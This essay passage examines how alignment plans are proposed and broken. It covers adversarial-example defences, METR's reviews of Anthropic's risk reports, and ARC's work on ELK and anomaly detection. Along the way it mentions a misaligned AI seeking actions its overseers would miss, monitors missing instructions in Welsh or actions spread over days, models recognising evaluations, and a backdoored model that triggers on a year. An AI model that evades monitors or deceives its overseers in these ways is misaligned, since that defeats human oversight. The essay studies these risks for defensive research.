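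But the same standard led to better algorithms. Five years after Khachiyan's result, Narendra Karmarkar introduced an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the shape. It has a good worst-case guarantee, and versions of it compete with simplex in practice. Roughgarden thinks worst-case analysis often predicts performance badly and is only moderately good at ranking algorithms, but has been tremendously useful for inspiring new ones. Researchers trying to improve worst-case performance have found thousands of algorithms, many practical.

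To explain why simplex is usually fast, Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary chooses any input x, and then small random noise g changes it slightly. If C is the running time and σ sets the amount of noise, the two measures are:

worst case = max over x of C(x)

smoothed = max over x of the average of C(x + σ‖x‖g)

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the input, so the noise is proportional to it. Suppose an algorithm takes a number between 0 and 1 as input. In the worst case, when the number is within a billionth of 0.5, it takes a million steps. Otherwise it takes ten. If noise moves the number by up to 0.01 in either direction, even an adversary who chooses exactly 0.5 has only a one in ten million chance of hitting the slow region, and the average is about 10.1 steps. If the algorithm were slow on every number from 0.4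 to 0.6, the noise wouldn't help.

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ, where σ is the amount of noise. Their original bound was enormous, and it grew about a billionfold when the noise was halved. Bach and Huiberts proved a bound that grows by only about 41% when the noise is halved, and showed that no version of simplex can do much better in this respect. People usually take these results to mean that the slow examples depend on very delicate details.

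A breaker could similarly test a failure story by changing its details slightly and checking whether the plan still fails. Christiano's story about simulated atoms still worked after he removed an impossible detail, which makes it more worrying than a story that works only for one exact arrangement. The comparison with the simplex method fails when something is searching for that exact arrangement. Nobody tries to give the method problems that slow it down, but a misaligned AI might look for the one action its overseers would miss.

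Smoothed analysis also shows how easily a convenient assumption can pass for an explanation. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, object that real problems don't look like the noisy ones in the theorem. Fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients in most real problems are non-zero, but the noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero coefficients, one version of simplex still takes exponential time on the Klee–Minty examples. Real coefficients may also depend on each other. When researchers randomly changed some coefficients in one practical problem by 0.1%, its old solution violated a constraint by 150% on average.

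Bach and colleagues therefore use textbooks, source code and interviews with developers to find out how people write and use simplex software before they choose assumptions and prove a theorem. They think a theorist who skips this research may pick whatever assumption makes the proof work and justify it afterwards. A builder who wants to dismiss a failure story faces the same temptation. "Training is too messy for that to happen" is a good answer only if somebody has studied what training does.

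Simplex users had decades of good results before anyone could explain them, and they could tell when the method was slow and try something else. Developers have no such record for AI systems much more capable than today's, and they might not notice a failure in time to try another plan. The simplex example is therefore a good reason to keep studying simple plans that have a counterexample, but it gives developers little reason to trust those plans.

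### Defences against adversarial examples

Someone can change the pixels of a cat picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier that had recognised the cat will call it something else. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples, and have spent more than a decade building defences against them and breaking those defences. Under the usual rules, the attacker knows exactly how the classifier works and may change each pixel of an ordinary picture by a small amount, such as 8 levels of brightness out of 255.

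Attackers have defeated most of the defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Attackers usually find a harmful change by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding random changes or steps that have no gradient, but the harmful pictures still existed. With better methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven.

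By 2020, nearly all researchers tested their defences against attacks designed for each one, which almost nobody had done in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences that represented different ideas and broke them all. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it properly to the new one.

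The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A complicated defence often depended on only one or two parts, so the attacker could concentrate on those. Some researchers had combined a new defence with adversarial training (training the classifier on altered pictures until it gets them right). Several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that nobody had tested the ideas behind the defences well enough, not that the ideas are worthless.

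This record supports part of Turner's complaint. Builders kept producing elaborate defences against the latest attack, while the method that held up best was fairly simple. But researchers learned this only because breakers kept attacking the defences. Average results on ordinary pictures, or against last year's attacks, would have made many useless defences look good.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected instead to the rules themselves, which they considered artificial. More than fifty papers used roughly the same rules, often citing security as the motivation. Yet Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing real case in which an attacker would have to make an undetectable change to a picture that somebody else had chosen. A popular example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving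 cars crash, but putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down would be much easier. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind visible changes, and spammers make their images from scratch rather than altering someone else's.

The usual measure of how much an image had changed was also poor. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values a lot. A defence might pass the standard test and give no protection against such a shift. It might also make the classifier worse at recognising ordinary stop signs, and in a car that loss would outweigh the added protection.

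The field had therefore narrowed its search in a slightly different way from the one Turner complains about. Researchers assumed that an attacker would choose pixels very cleverly but do little else. A solution to the worst case covers only the cases that the researchers included. Athalye and colleagues note that training on one kind of small change gives only limited protection against others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists this as a weakness of adversarial training, along with lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and poor scaling to large models. Defences that come with a proof usually cover only changes too small for people to notice.

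Moving to language models removed some of the artificial limits but didn't make progress easier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even the toy problem with small pixel changes remains largely unsolved and that the problems that followed it are harder. Someone attacking a chatbot can write anything, and researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer. People still find better attacks by hand than automated searches do, so a builder can't easily test a defence against the strongest ones. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

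They also consider the reply that this is what studying the real problem involves, and that the small-change rules were only ever a stand-in for it. They answer that researchers should say whether they are working on real security or scientific understanding. A paper about real security can demonstrate an attack on a vaguely defined system if the harm is clear. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should study a precise sub-problem, even an artificial one, because researchers who can't solve that have little hope of solving the harder, vaguer one. By this standard, ELK's imaginary diamond vault is a legitimate subject of study, but a strategy that fails there may still work as a practical safety measure.

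### Keeping dropped plans open

Several things suggest that a search has become too narrow:

- Each new version of a plan is more complicated than the last, and each addition answers only the latest objection.
- Easy versions of the problem fail in the same way as hard ones, as with Turner's strawberry. The plans may share a bad assumption.
- Nobody can describe a real situation that fits the rules of the game.
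- Researchers rejected a simple plan because of something that they could have tested but didn't.

None of these is conclusive. A hard problem may need a complicated solution, and researchers may be stuck because what they are attempting is impossible. But any of them is a good reason to revisit the plans that researchers dropped.

That is much easier if they wrote down why they dropped each one. The record should include the assumption behind the objection, since a change in that assumption is what would make the plan worth another look. For three plans from earlier in the debate, it might look like this:

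| Plan | Objection | What the objection assumes | What should reopen the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward an agent for approaching diamonds | It may learn to pursue reward | The agent models its training early enough for rewards to strengthen that model | Experiments show that rewards strengthen the concept of a diamond first |
| Penalise an ELK reporter for computing time | A human simulator may be faster than an honest reporter | The training questions are easy enough to simulate people cheaply | Someone designs questions that make simulation expensive |
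| Train AI systems by debate | A dishonest debater can hide a flaw that nobody can find | The honest side has to find the flaw to win | Someone invents rules under which it doesn't |

The last of these has already happened with the prover-estimator protocol of 2025. Researchers could return to debate with a specific problem to solve because Barnes and Christiano had described exactly what went wrong with it.

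Researchers can also decide in advance what would make them give up an approach, which helps if they are attached to a simple plan rather than a complicated one. Turner did this in the essay on inner and outer alignment, writing that a year without experimentally confirmed insights from the chisel view would be a reason to be more pessimistic about it.

Finally, a builder should work out the downsides of each repair. Turner imagines an AI that already cares about people. To make it more robust, developers put it in a simulated situation where someone outside the laboratory is dying and there is no time to ask permission to leave. The AI leaves to help, and the developers penalise it. They intend the penalty to discourage escape, but it may make the AI care less about people.

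A repair can also increase the total risk by making developers less likely to use the plan. Suppose a plan has a 2% chance of failing in the way a breaker describes, and a repair would remove that risk. But the repair slows the system down, so there is a 10% chance that developers will use an unprotected system instead, and that system fails half the time. The total risk therefore rises from 2% to 5%. The repair reduces the risk only if the chance that developers abandon the plan is below 4%.

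## What flaws found, or not found, say about the whole plan

A repair is worth making only if the rest of the plan can work, and a breaker is often unsure whether it can. In a footnote to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski imagines a breaker who vaguely feels that a whole plan is doomed but can find only small technical flaws. Demski thinks these flaws are useful even if the plan is doomed, because each one rules out a version of it.

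How much it helps to find a flaw in one version of a plan depends on how many other versions there are. A builder who changes one detail after each objection may never run out of new versions, like the learner who needed 1,023 guesses because each counterexample eliminated only one candidate. The repairs can also mislead people, because a plan that has been fixed ten times looks safer than it did at the start, even if the breaker is right to feel that none of the fixes addressed the real problem.

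Demski describes an early stage of the game, in which plans and objections are informal, and a late stage, in which both are precise. A fiddly technical objection is usually a good sign, because it suggests that the breaker found the informal plan plausible and wants to see the details. A builder who hears only technical objections will therefore feel encouraged, so a breaker who privately thinks the plan is hopeless should say so when listing its flaws, even if they can't explain why.

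Small flaws can also be clues to a large one. Suppose a plan relies on a monitor that watches an AI's actions, and a breaker finds that the monitor misses instructions in Welsh, files compressed twice and actions spread over several days. The builder can easily patch each flaw, but together they suggest that the monitor catches only what its designers thought of, which is an objection to the whole plan. The translation objection to iterated amplification may have been such a clue, since it looked narrow but resembled the objection that later changed Christiano's mind.

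### Local and global counterexamples

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, studied how a flaw in an argument affects its conclusion. His *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is a dialogue between a teacher and students about Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, the formula is:

V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

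The teacher's proof treats the surface as a sheet of rubber. The teacher removes one face and stretches the rest flat, and the total should now be 1. Next, the teacher draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. The teacher then removes the triangles one at a time, saying each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, which also leaves the total unchanged. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, so the total is 1, as the proof requires.

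A student objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the sheet takes away only a face. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a step in the proof. The formula still holds for the cube, and the teacher only has to remove the triangles in a suitable order, working inwards from the boundary. Another student suggests a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the total is 4. It is a global counterexample, because it refutes the formula itself.

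The CrowdStrike outage was a local counterexample to DeepMind's argument about scheming, because it refuted a premise about people but not the conclusion about Gemini. The three-step catastrophe was a global counterexample, because it refuted the claim itself that a quantilizer stays safe over many decisions. The safety proof contained no mistake, but the builder had relied on an unstated assumption about the base distribution, which Lakatos calls a hidden lemma.

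A global counterexample doesn't always defeat a plan. The builder could answer the three-step catastrophe, for example, by ranking whole sequences of decisions. But a local counterexample can defeat a plan if nobody finds another way to make the step. The breaker should therefore also ask whether a repaired plan would still work for the reason the builder originally gave. If so, the flaw needs only a patch, but if the builder has to find a new reason, the original plan has failed, even if the new one keeps its name.

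Lakatos's students respond to counterexamples in several ways, and builders can do the same:

| Response | With polyhedra | With an alignment plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monster-barring: redefine a term to exclude the case | A hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron | Monitoring that missed an attack wasn't really careful monitoring |
| Monster-adjustment: reinterpret the case so that it fits | A star-shaped solid has 60 triangular faces, not 12 star-shaped ones, and then obeys the formula | By "the diamond is safe" the AI meant that it looks safe on camera, so its answer was honest |
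| Exception-barring: retreat to cases that seem safe | The formula holds for solids without hollows or tunnels | The plan works for every AI except very capable ones |
| Surrender: give up the claim | The formula is false | The plan is useless |
| Lemma-incorporation: find the false step and make it a condition | The formula holds for any solid that can be stretched flat after losing a face | A debate gives reliable answers if the argument is stable |

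Lakatos prefers the last response because it makes the mistake part of a more accurate theorem. Monster-barring can go on indefinitely. One student redefines a polyhedron as a surface, so that the hollow cube becomes two polyhedra. Another student then joins two pyramids along an edge and gets a total of 3, so the first student needs another definition. Each new definition protects the formula, but nobody learns why it failed.

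Some exclusions are reasonable. The ELK report sets aside cases where it isn't clear that the owner has lost anything, such as when a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one by one. Christiano and colleagues stated this rule before the game began. A builder who excluded perfect false pictures, however, would exclude the thefts that the owner wants to know about.

### When a theory outweighs a counterexample

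Most philosophers gave up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief after Gettier's cases. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that this may have been a mistake. He accepts that a man who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't seem to know the time, but he questions whether we should trust that impression. People have strong but mistaken intuitions about many things. In some experiments, for example, they judge two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. Moral philosophers don't abandon utilitarianism every time it recommends something that seems wrong, and Weatherson sees no good reason to abandon theories of knowledge so much more readily.

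He proposes four tests for a philosophical theory:

- It should agree with most intuitions about particular cases.
- It shouldn't have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
- It should pick out something theoretically important, as the modern definition of "fish" does by leaving out whales.
- It should be simple.

Justified true belief does badly on the first test but seems to do better than its rivals on the other three, and Weatherson thinks this may be enough to make it correct. He still thinks that each counterexample counts against a theory to some degree, and that a theory that contradicts nearly every intuition is false for that reason. A counterexample counts for less if it rests on a weak intuition or if the theorist can explain away its appeal. For example, Gilbert Ryle thought an ordinary act like scratching your head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice could explain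 why it seems so. People rarely call an action voluntary unless they suspect something is wrong with it, so the word sounds odd here even though it is accurate.

*Don't Believe the Hype* argues that a counterexample shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false. In philosophy, the crucial assumption is that judging imaginary cases by intuition is a good way to find out the truth.

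Only part of this applies to alignment. A definition of knowledge does no harm when it misclassifies a man who reads the right time off a stopped clock, but if the breaker's scenario happens, the damage is done however simple the plan was. The breaker also doesn't need a subtle intuition to classify the outcome, since everyone agrees that a stolen diamond is gone.

But the breaker does rely on judgements about what training would produce, and these can be wrong. If a builder had a theory of training that had correctly predicted many experiments, they could reasonably trust it over a failure story that contradicted it. The builder should then explain, as Grice did, why the story seemed convincing. Nobody has a theory with such a record for AI systems much more capable than today's, so for now this defence is weak for those systems, which is where builders most need it.

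### Soares on the hard part of the problem

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Nate Soares of MIRI went through a series of alignment plans and argued that most of them don't address the same problem. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will generalise far beyond its training, perhaps to mastery of physics and bioengineering, and that whatever made it behave well will not generalise as far. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but once people were capable enough to invent contraception, they used it.

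One was Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation, which is how an AI should extend a goal to situations that its training didn't cover. In a toy version, a classifier learns from pictures of smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written on them and sad faces with the word "SAD". It could learn to recognise either the expression or the word, since both fit the training data. The two rules give different answers only when the expression and the word conflict, as when a smiling face carries the word "SAD".

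Soares thought that asking people about ambiguous cases was an important part of the plan. Armstrong replied in the comments that it was a minor part, and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down. His team mainly wanted the AI to generate several possible extensions of its reward, including at least one that humanity would survive, and then select a survivable one. Asking people was only one possible way to select it. He added that every selection method would fail if the AI couldn't generate a survivable candidate, and that his team was concentrating on generating one.

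Armstrong's reply shows that Soares partly misdescribed the plan, but it also gives a breaker something specific to attack. A counterexample would specify some training data and the candidates a capable AI would generate from it, then show that all of them end badly. In the toy version, the candidates might be "make more pictures of smiles" and "write HAPPY on more things", neither of which would make anyone happy. A breaker could also accept that the list contains a good candidate and ask why a capable AI would adopt it as a goal. This objection is closer to Soares's worry, since an AI can understand what people want without caring about it.

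To turn a doubt like this into a counterexample, the breaker has to name what the plan relies on to keep the AI well behaved. The breaker then describes something else training could have produced that would look the same during training, and explains how greater ability would make the two behave differently. The human simulator came from this kind of work. Before it, a critic could say only that an AI might learn to tell people what they want to hear.

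If the breaker can't do this, the doubt may still be correct. It may depend on terms that nobody has defined well enough, a kind of confusion that Demski thinks holds the field back. Or it may apply equally to every plan, like Shah's story about a rule that misfires in a new situation. Such a doubt can't help anyone choose between plans, though it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to build the AI at all.

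Losing an argument is also weak evidence that a doubt is mistaken. A builder who has defended a plan for years has an answer ready for most objections, so a newcomer will probably lose the argument whether or not the plan is sound. A critic can make such a doubt easier to assess by writing it as a list of separate obstacles, as David Matolcsi did with his doubts about ARC's later research.

The value of an unexplained doubt depends on the track record of the person who has it. Weatherson discusses a complaint by the philosopher Robert Cummins that nobody can calibrate intuitions. Galileo could point his telescope at a distant mountain and then check what he saw up close, but there is no similar test for an intuition about knowledge. A breaker's intuitions are easier to check, because the breaker can write down which new plans seem doomed, wait a few years, and see which ones others have broken.

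Suppose a breaker feels that a plan is doomed in 80% of cases where it later turns out to have a fatal flaw, and in 40% of cases where it doesn't. If this breaker feels that a new plan is doomed, someone who thought it had a 50% chance of such a flaw should raise that to about 67%. If the breaker felt that way about every plan, the feeling would carry no information. Any record of how often a breaker's feelings were right will always be incomplete, because a plan that nobody has broken may still have a fatal flaw.

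### Whether severe misalignment is the default

People also differ in what they expect when they have no specific argument either way. In the original version of *My research methodology*, Christiano called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this was a bizarre way to describe the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He feared that a newcomer would conclude that a large model trained to please human raters is safe unless someone adds strange extra code. He compared the situation to a buffer overflow, a common security bug, in a world where nobody can yet write code that avoids it.

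Christiano still felt fine about what he had written, but he changed the sentence because two people had found it confusing. He explained it with the analogy of a malicious file that, when you unzip it, makes your computer record everything you type and send it to a stranger. This may be the default for carelessly written software, but it is still a strange and extreme failure, and a programmer should be able to prevent it whatever the facts about file compression are.

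Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky on the substance, arguing that severe misalignment may not be the default result of people's attempts to build useful AI, even if it is the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He was more hopeful about new alignment techniques, which he guessed might remove 25–50% of the total risk. More of their disagreement came from his view that improvised methods are much more likely than Yudkowsky thought to work until early AI systems have completely changed the situation.

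Another commenter thought it was trivial to call a failure preventable, since dying in a fireball after strapping rockets to an armchair to fly up to your roof is preventable too. Christiano answered that he didn't think the claim was trivial, and that it was all he wanted to say. He has a strong sense that a programmer who knew what they were doing could avoid writing software that searches for ways to kill them, but no such sense about building a bridge that stands up even in the worst case.

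Christiano's confidence is the optimistic counterpart of the doomed feeling in Demski's example, since he can't yet point to an algorithm that justifies it. He puts the chance that the task is possible at 50%, largely because of "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and says it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. But he also uses his intuition to examine smaller problems, asking whether each one still feels like it should obviously be solvable. A breaker could use a pessimistic intuition in the same way, by asking at which step of the plan the feeling of doom first appears.

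Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano gave evidence in this exchange that would settle the question. They were partly discussing different things. Yudkowsky's claim was about strong optimization and Christiano's was about what developers are likely to build, so someone could agree with both. The disagreement still affects how much a flawed safety argument should worry people, because their position on it determines what they expect to happen if the argument fails.

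### What survival is worth

By Schneier's law, the fact that nobody has broken a plan means little if only its builder has tried, though builders often point it out. Suppose a new plan has an 80% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the builder would notice such a flaw only 5% of the time. If the builder looks and finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls only to about 79%.

Other people's failures can count for much more. Suppose each outside attacker has a 30% chance of finding the flaw if there is one, and ten of them try independently. The chance that they all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the plan is flawed after ten failures is:

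(0.8 × 0.028) / (0.8 × 0.028 + 0.2) ≈ 10%

This assumes that every flaw is one the attackers could find. Suppose half of the possible flaws are invisible to all of them, perhaps because they appear only in systems more capable than any the attackers have studied. The chance that a flawed plan survives is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.028, or about 51%, and the calculation becomes:

(0.8 × 0.514) / (0.8 × 0.514 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

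Adding more attackers of the same kind hardly helps. Even if a million of them found nothing, the chance of a flaw would still be about 67%. A different kind of attacker would help a lot more. If the eleventh attacker could find half of the flaws that the other ten couldn't, and found nothing, the chance would fall to about 51%.

The attackers may also not be independent. If all ten read the same report and try the same tactic, their ten failures may be little more evidence than one failure, which lowers the chance of a flaw only from 80% to about 74%. The ELK contest gives some reason to worry about this. Its entrants were builders rather than attackers, but they had very similar ideas after reading the same report.

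Nobody knows the real values of these numbers for an alignment plan. A builder who cites a plan's survival should at least say who attacked it, how long they spent, and whether they have found flaws of this kind in other plans. The second cipher from Schneier's client lasted two days, twice as long as his first, but it still wasn't secure.

The flaws people find can help estimate how many remain. Software engineers sometimes do this with a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Two reviewers examine the same plan separately. Suppose the first finds six flaws, the second finds five, and three are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, so a reasonable guess is that the second's five flaws are half of the total, which would be ten. Together they found eight different flaws, so about two remain. If they had found only one flaw in common, the estimated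 total would be 30, with about 20 remaining.

The method works only if the reviewers are independent and all flaws are about equally easy to find. If some flaws are much more obvious than others, both reviewers will find the obvious ones, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that neither reviewer could have found.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A builder may have a positive argument that a plan is safe, which is worth more than a record of failed attacks. But the argument might contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg consider this possibility in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which uses the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as its main example. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

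P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The safety argument gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and in that case the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The total risk is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Having somebody check the argument would be far more useful than improving its conclusion from one in a million to one in a billion, which would make almost no difference to the total.

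An argument can be unsound because of a mistake in the underlying theory, the simplified model of the situation, or the calculation. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with more than twice the power they expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its forms of lithium would stay inert. Even perfect arithmetic would have given them the wrong prediction. The early error in the prover-estimator theorem is an example from alignment. Even a correct proof covers only the situations it describes. Christiano expects that for almost any practical system with a security proof, he could quickly think of attacks the proof doesn't rule out.

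The formula also shows how specific objections and general doubts both affect the estimated risk. A specific flaw lowers P(A), the chance that the argument is sound. A general view about what AI systems do by default affects P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Suppose two people agree that a safety argument has a 10% chance of being unsound. One thinks AI will almost certainly be severely misaligned without a sound argument, and puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at 95%. The other puts it at 5%. The possibility that the argument is unsound then contributes 9.5 percentage points of risk in the first person's estimate and half a point in the second's. They could agree about every flaw in the argument and still disagree about whether to use the system.

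### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from the AI company Anthropic makes an argument of this kind, concluding that as of July the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected is very unlikely. Another is that the company's own analysis of the possible threats is sufficient, which in effect means that the other arguments haven't left out anything important. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

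In October, METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

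The review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

The reviewers found what Lakatos called local counterexamples, but no global one. They doubted steps in Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion for a different reason, which will weaken as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's argument has a 50% chance of being unsound. If the chance of catastrophe given an unsound argument is 0.1% with a limited model, this adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. If that chance rises to 10% with a more capable model, the added risk is 5 percentage points, even if no one has found a new flaw in the argument.

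METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's safety reporting earlier in the year. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, didn't think the report adequately supported this conclusion. In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

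## Whether rounds of criticism have produced progress

METR could reach a verdict on Anthropic's argument after one fairly light review. It is harder to say whether years of proposing and breaking alignment plans have brought anyone closer to a plan that works. The clearest sign would be a plan that survives determined attack, but researchers might also come away with other things worth having:

- A sharper problem. ELK is easier to work on than "make sure the AI doesn't fool us".
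- An objection that people can use again. The human simulator defeated most of the plans in the ELK contest.
- A proof that some kind of plan can't work, which tells people to stop looking there or to change an assumption.
- A method that is useful for something else, even if the plan it came from fails.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, defended failed proposals in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He wouldn't have bet on any of the proposals of the time, but he thought the field was making progress because research often advances through wrong ideas that reveal something about the problem. This view is reasonable as long as someone can say what a particular failure revealed. For example, the failure of imitative generalization showed that people could adopt an excellent description of the world and still be unable to find the diamond in it. When a plan fails because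 of a counterexample its author could have looked up, only the author learns something.

### ARC's forecasts

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested the method the longest, and its researchers made forecasts along the way. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story, but set no deadline. He added that a failed search would probably still turn up some "hard cases", simple situations in which severe misalignment feels inevitable. In the ELK report, ARC said it hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022.

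No strategy has survived criticism. The forecast about hard cases did better, because the diamond vault with its nine features is a hard case. By the end of 2022, ARC had run its contest and published a paper on a new line of research, but it had not solved ELK or proved that no solution exists. Whether that was significant progress depends on how the new research turns out.

In August 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His 2021 forecast was higher, but it was about whether a strategy would look unbreakable on paper, while the new goals include working methods for networks trained on real-world data. He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, whereas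 the 2021 forecast had no date by which it could fail.

He still considers the gamble worthwhile. He puts the chance that existing alignment methods fail before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, and thinks ARC's plan is the most promising single backup. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

### Explaining what a network does

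After the contest, ARC turned from penalties on the reporter to the more basic problem of explaining why a network behaves as it does. Its researchers start from how mathematicians guess at answers they can't prove. For example, a quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6, so if the two properties were unrelated, one number in 24 would have both. The true figure is one in 12. The guess is wrong because every number with either property is even. Half of the even numbers are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, and multiplying these fractions gives a sixth of the even numbers, or one in 12 of all numbers.

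ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. The reasoner presumes that things are unrelated and corrects the estimate when somebody points out a connection. ARC's central conjecture, the no-coincidence principle, is that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason that doesn't take much longer to state than the fact it explains.

Suppose a program takes 20 binary digits as input and outputs five. If its outputs were random, the chance that it would never output five zeros is 31/32 multiplied by itself about a million times, which is a decimal with more than 14,000 zeros after the point. A program that never outputs five zeros must therefore have something unusual about it. Perhaps its last output digit depends on only three of the inputs and is always 1. Then there are only eight cases, and the chance that all eight give a 1 is 1 in 256, which is not very surprising.

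A trained network that nearly always gives the right answer is surprising in the same way. ARC hopes to build an explanation automatically as the network is trained. People couldn't read the explanation, which might be as large as the network, but an algorithm could use it to answer questions about what the network will do.

One such question is whether the network has produced an answer for the usual reasons. During training, the predictor forecasts a diamond on the vault camera because a diamond is there. If it forecasts a diamond one night because of a false picture, the explanation from training no longer accounts for the forecast, and the owner gets a warning. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Its appeal is that nobody has to label the tampering, so a human simulator has no human answers to copy. But Michael Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, wrote in 2026 that nobody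 had stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He couldn't say how it would work, and ARC had mostly set it aside.

ARC has done more on low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of events too rare to turn up in tests. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, explains why ordinary testing isn't enough. Developers might establish that a model does something terrible on at most one input in a million, but if people gave it a billion inputs a day, it could still do so a thousand times a day.

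Looking inside the model could help estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of all three is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately would take about three million samples in total, whereas waiting for the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸. As with imperfect safeguards, a shared cause could make the true risk far higher, so the explanation of the model's structure has to rule out such causes.

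In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, describes some early results on estimating the probability of rare events in small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the model's internals beat plain sampling, but methods that ignored the internals and concentrated on the inputs most likely to cause the rare event did better still. Hilton nevertheless expects more from using the internals, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

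### Objections from a former insider

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. ARC supported him in writing about the plan's obstacles, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) recommends his three posts.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text usually did. The full explanation involves an election and the history behind it, which aren't in the network, so ARC would have to accept the pattern as a brute regularity. But someone could also treat "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as a brute regularity. That would defeat the purpose, because a model that is only pretending to be good also behaves well in tests. ARC therefore needed a way to tell these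 two kinds of regularity apart, and Matolcsi didn't think it had one.

He also doubted that the search for explanations would focus on the right things, a problem ARC called capacity allocation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards good explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive people. Limiting the search to explaining what the model itself understands might help, but Matolcsi wasn't sure this made sense.

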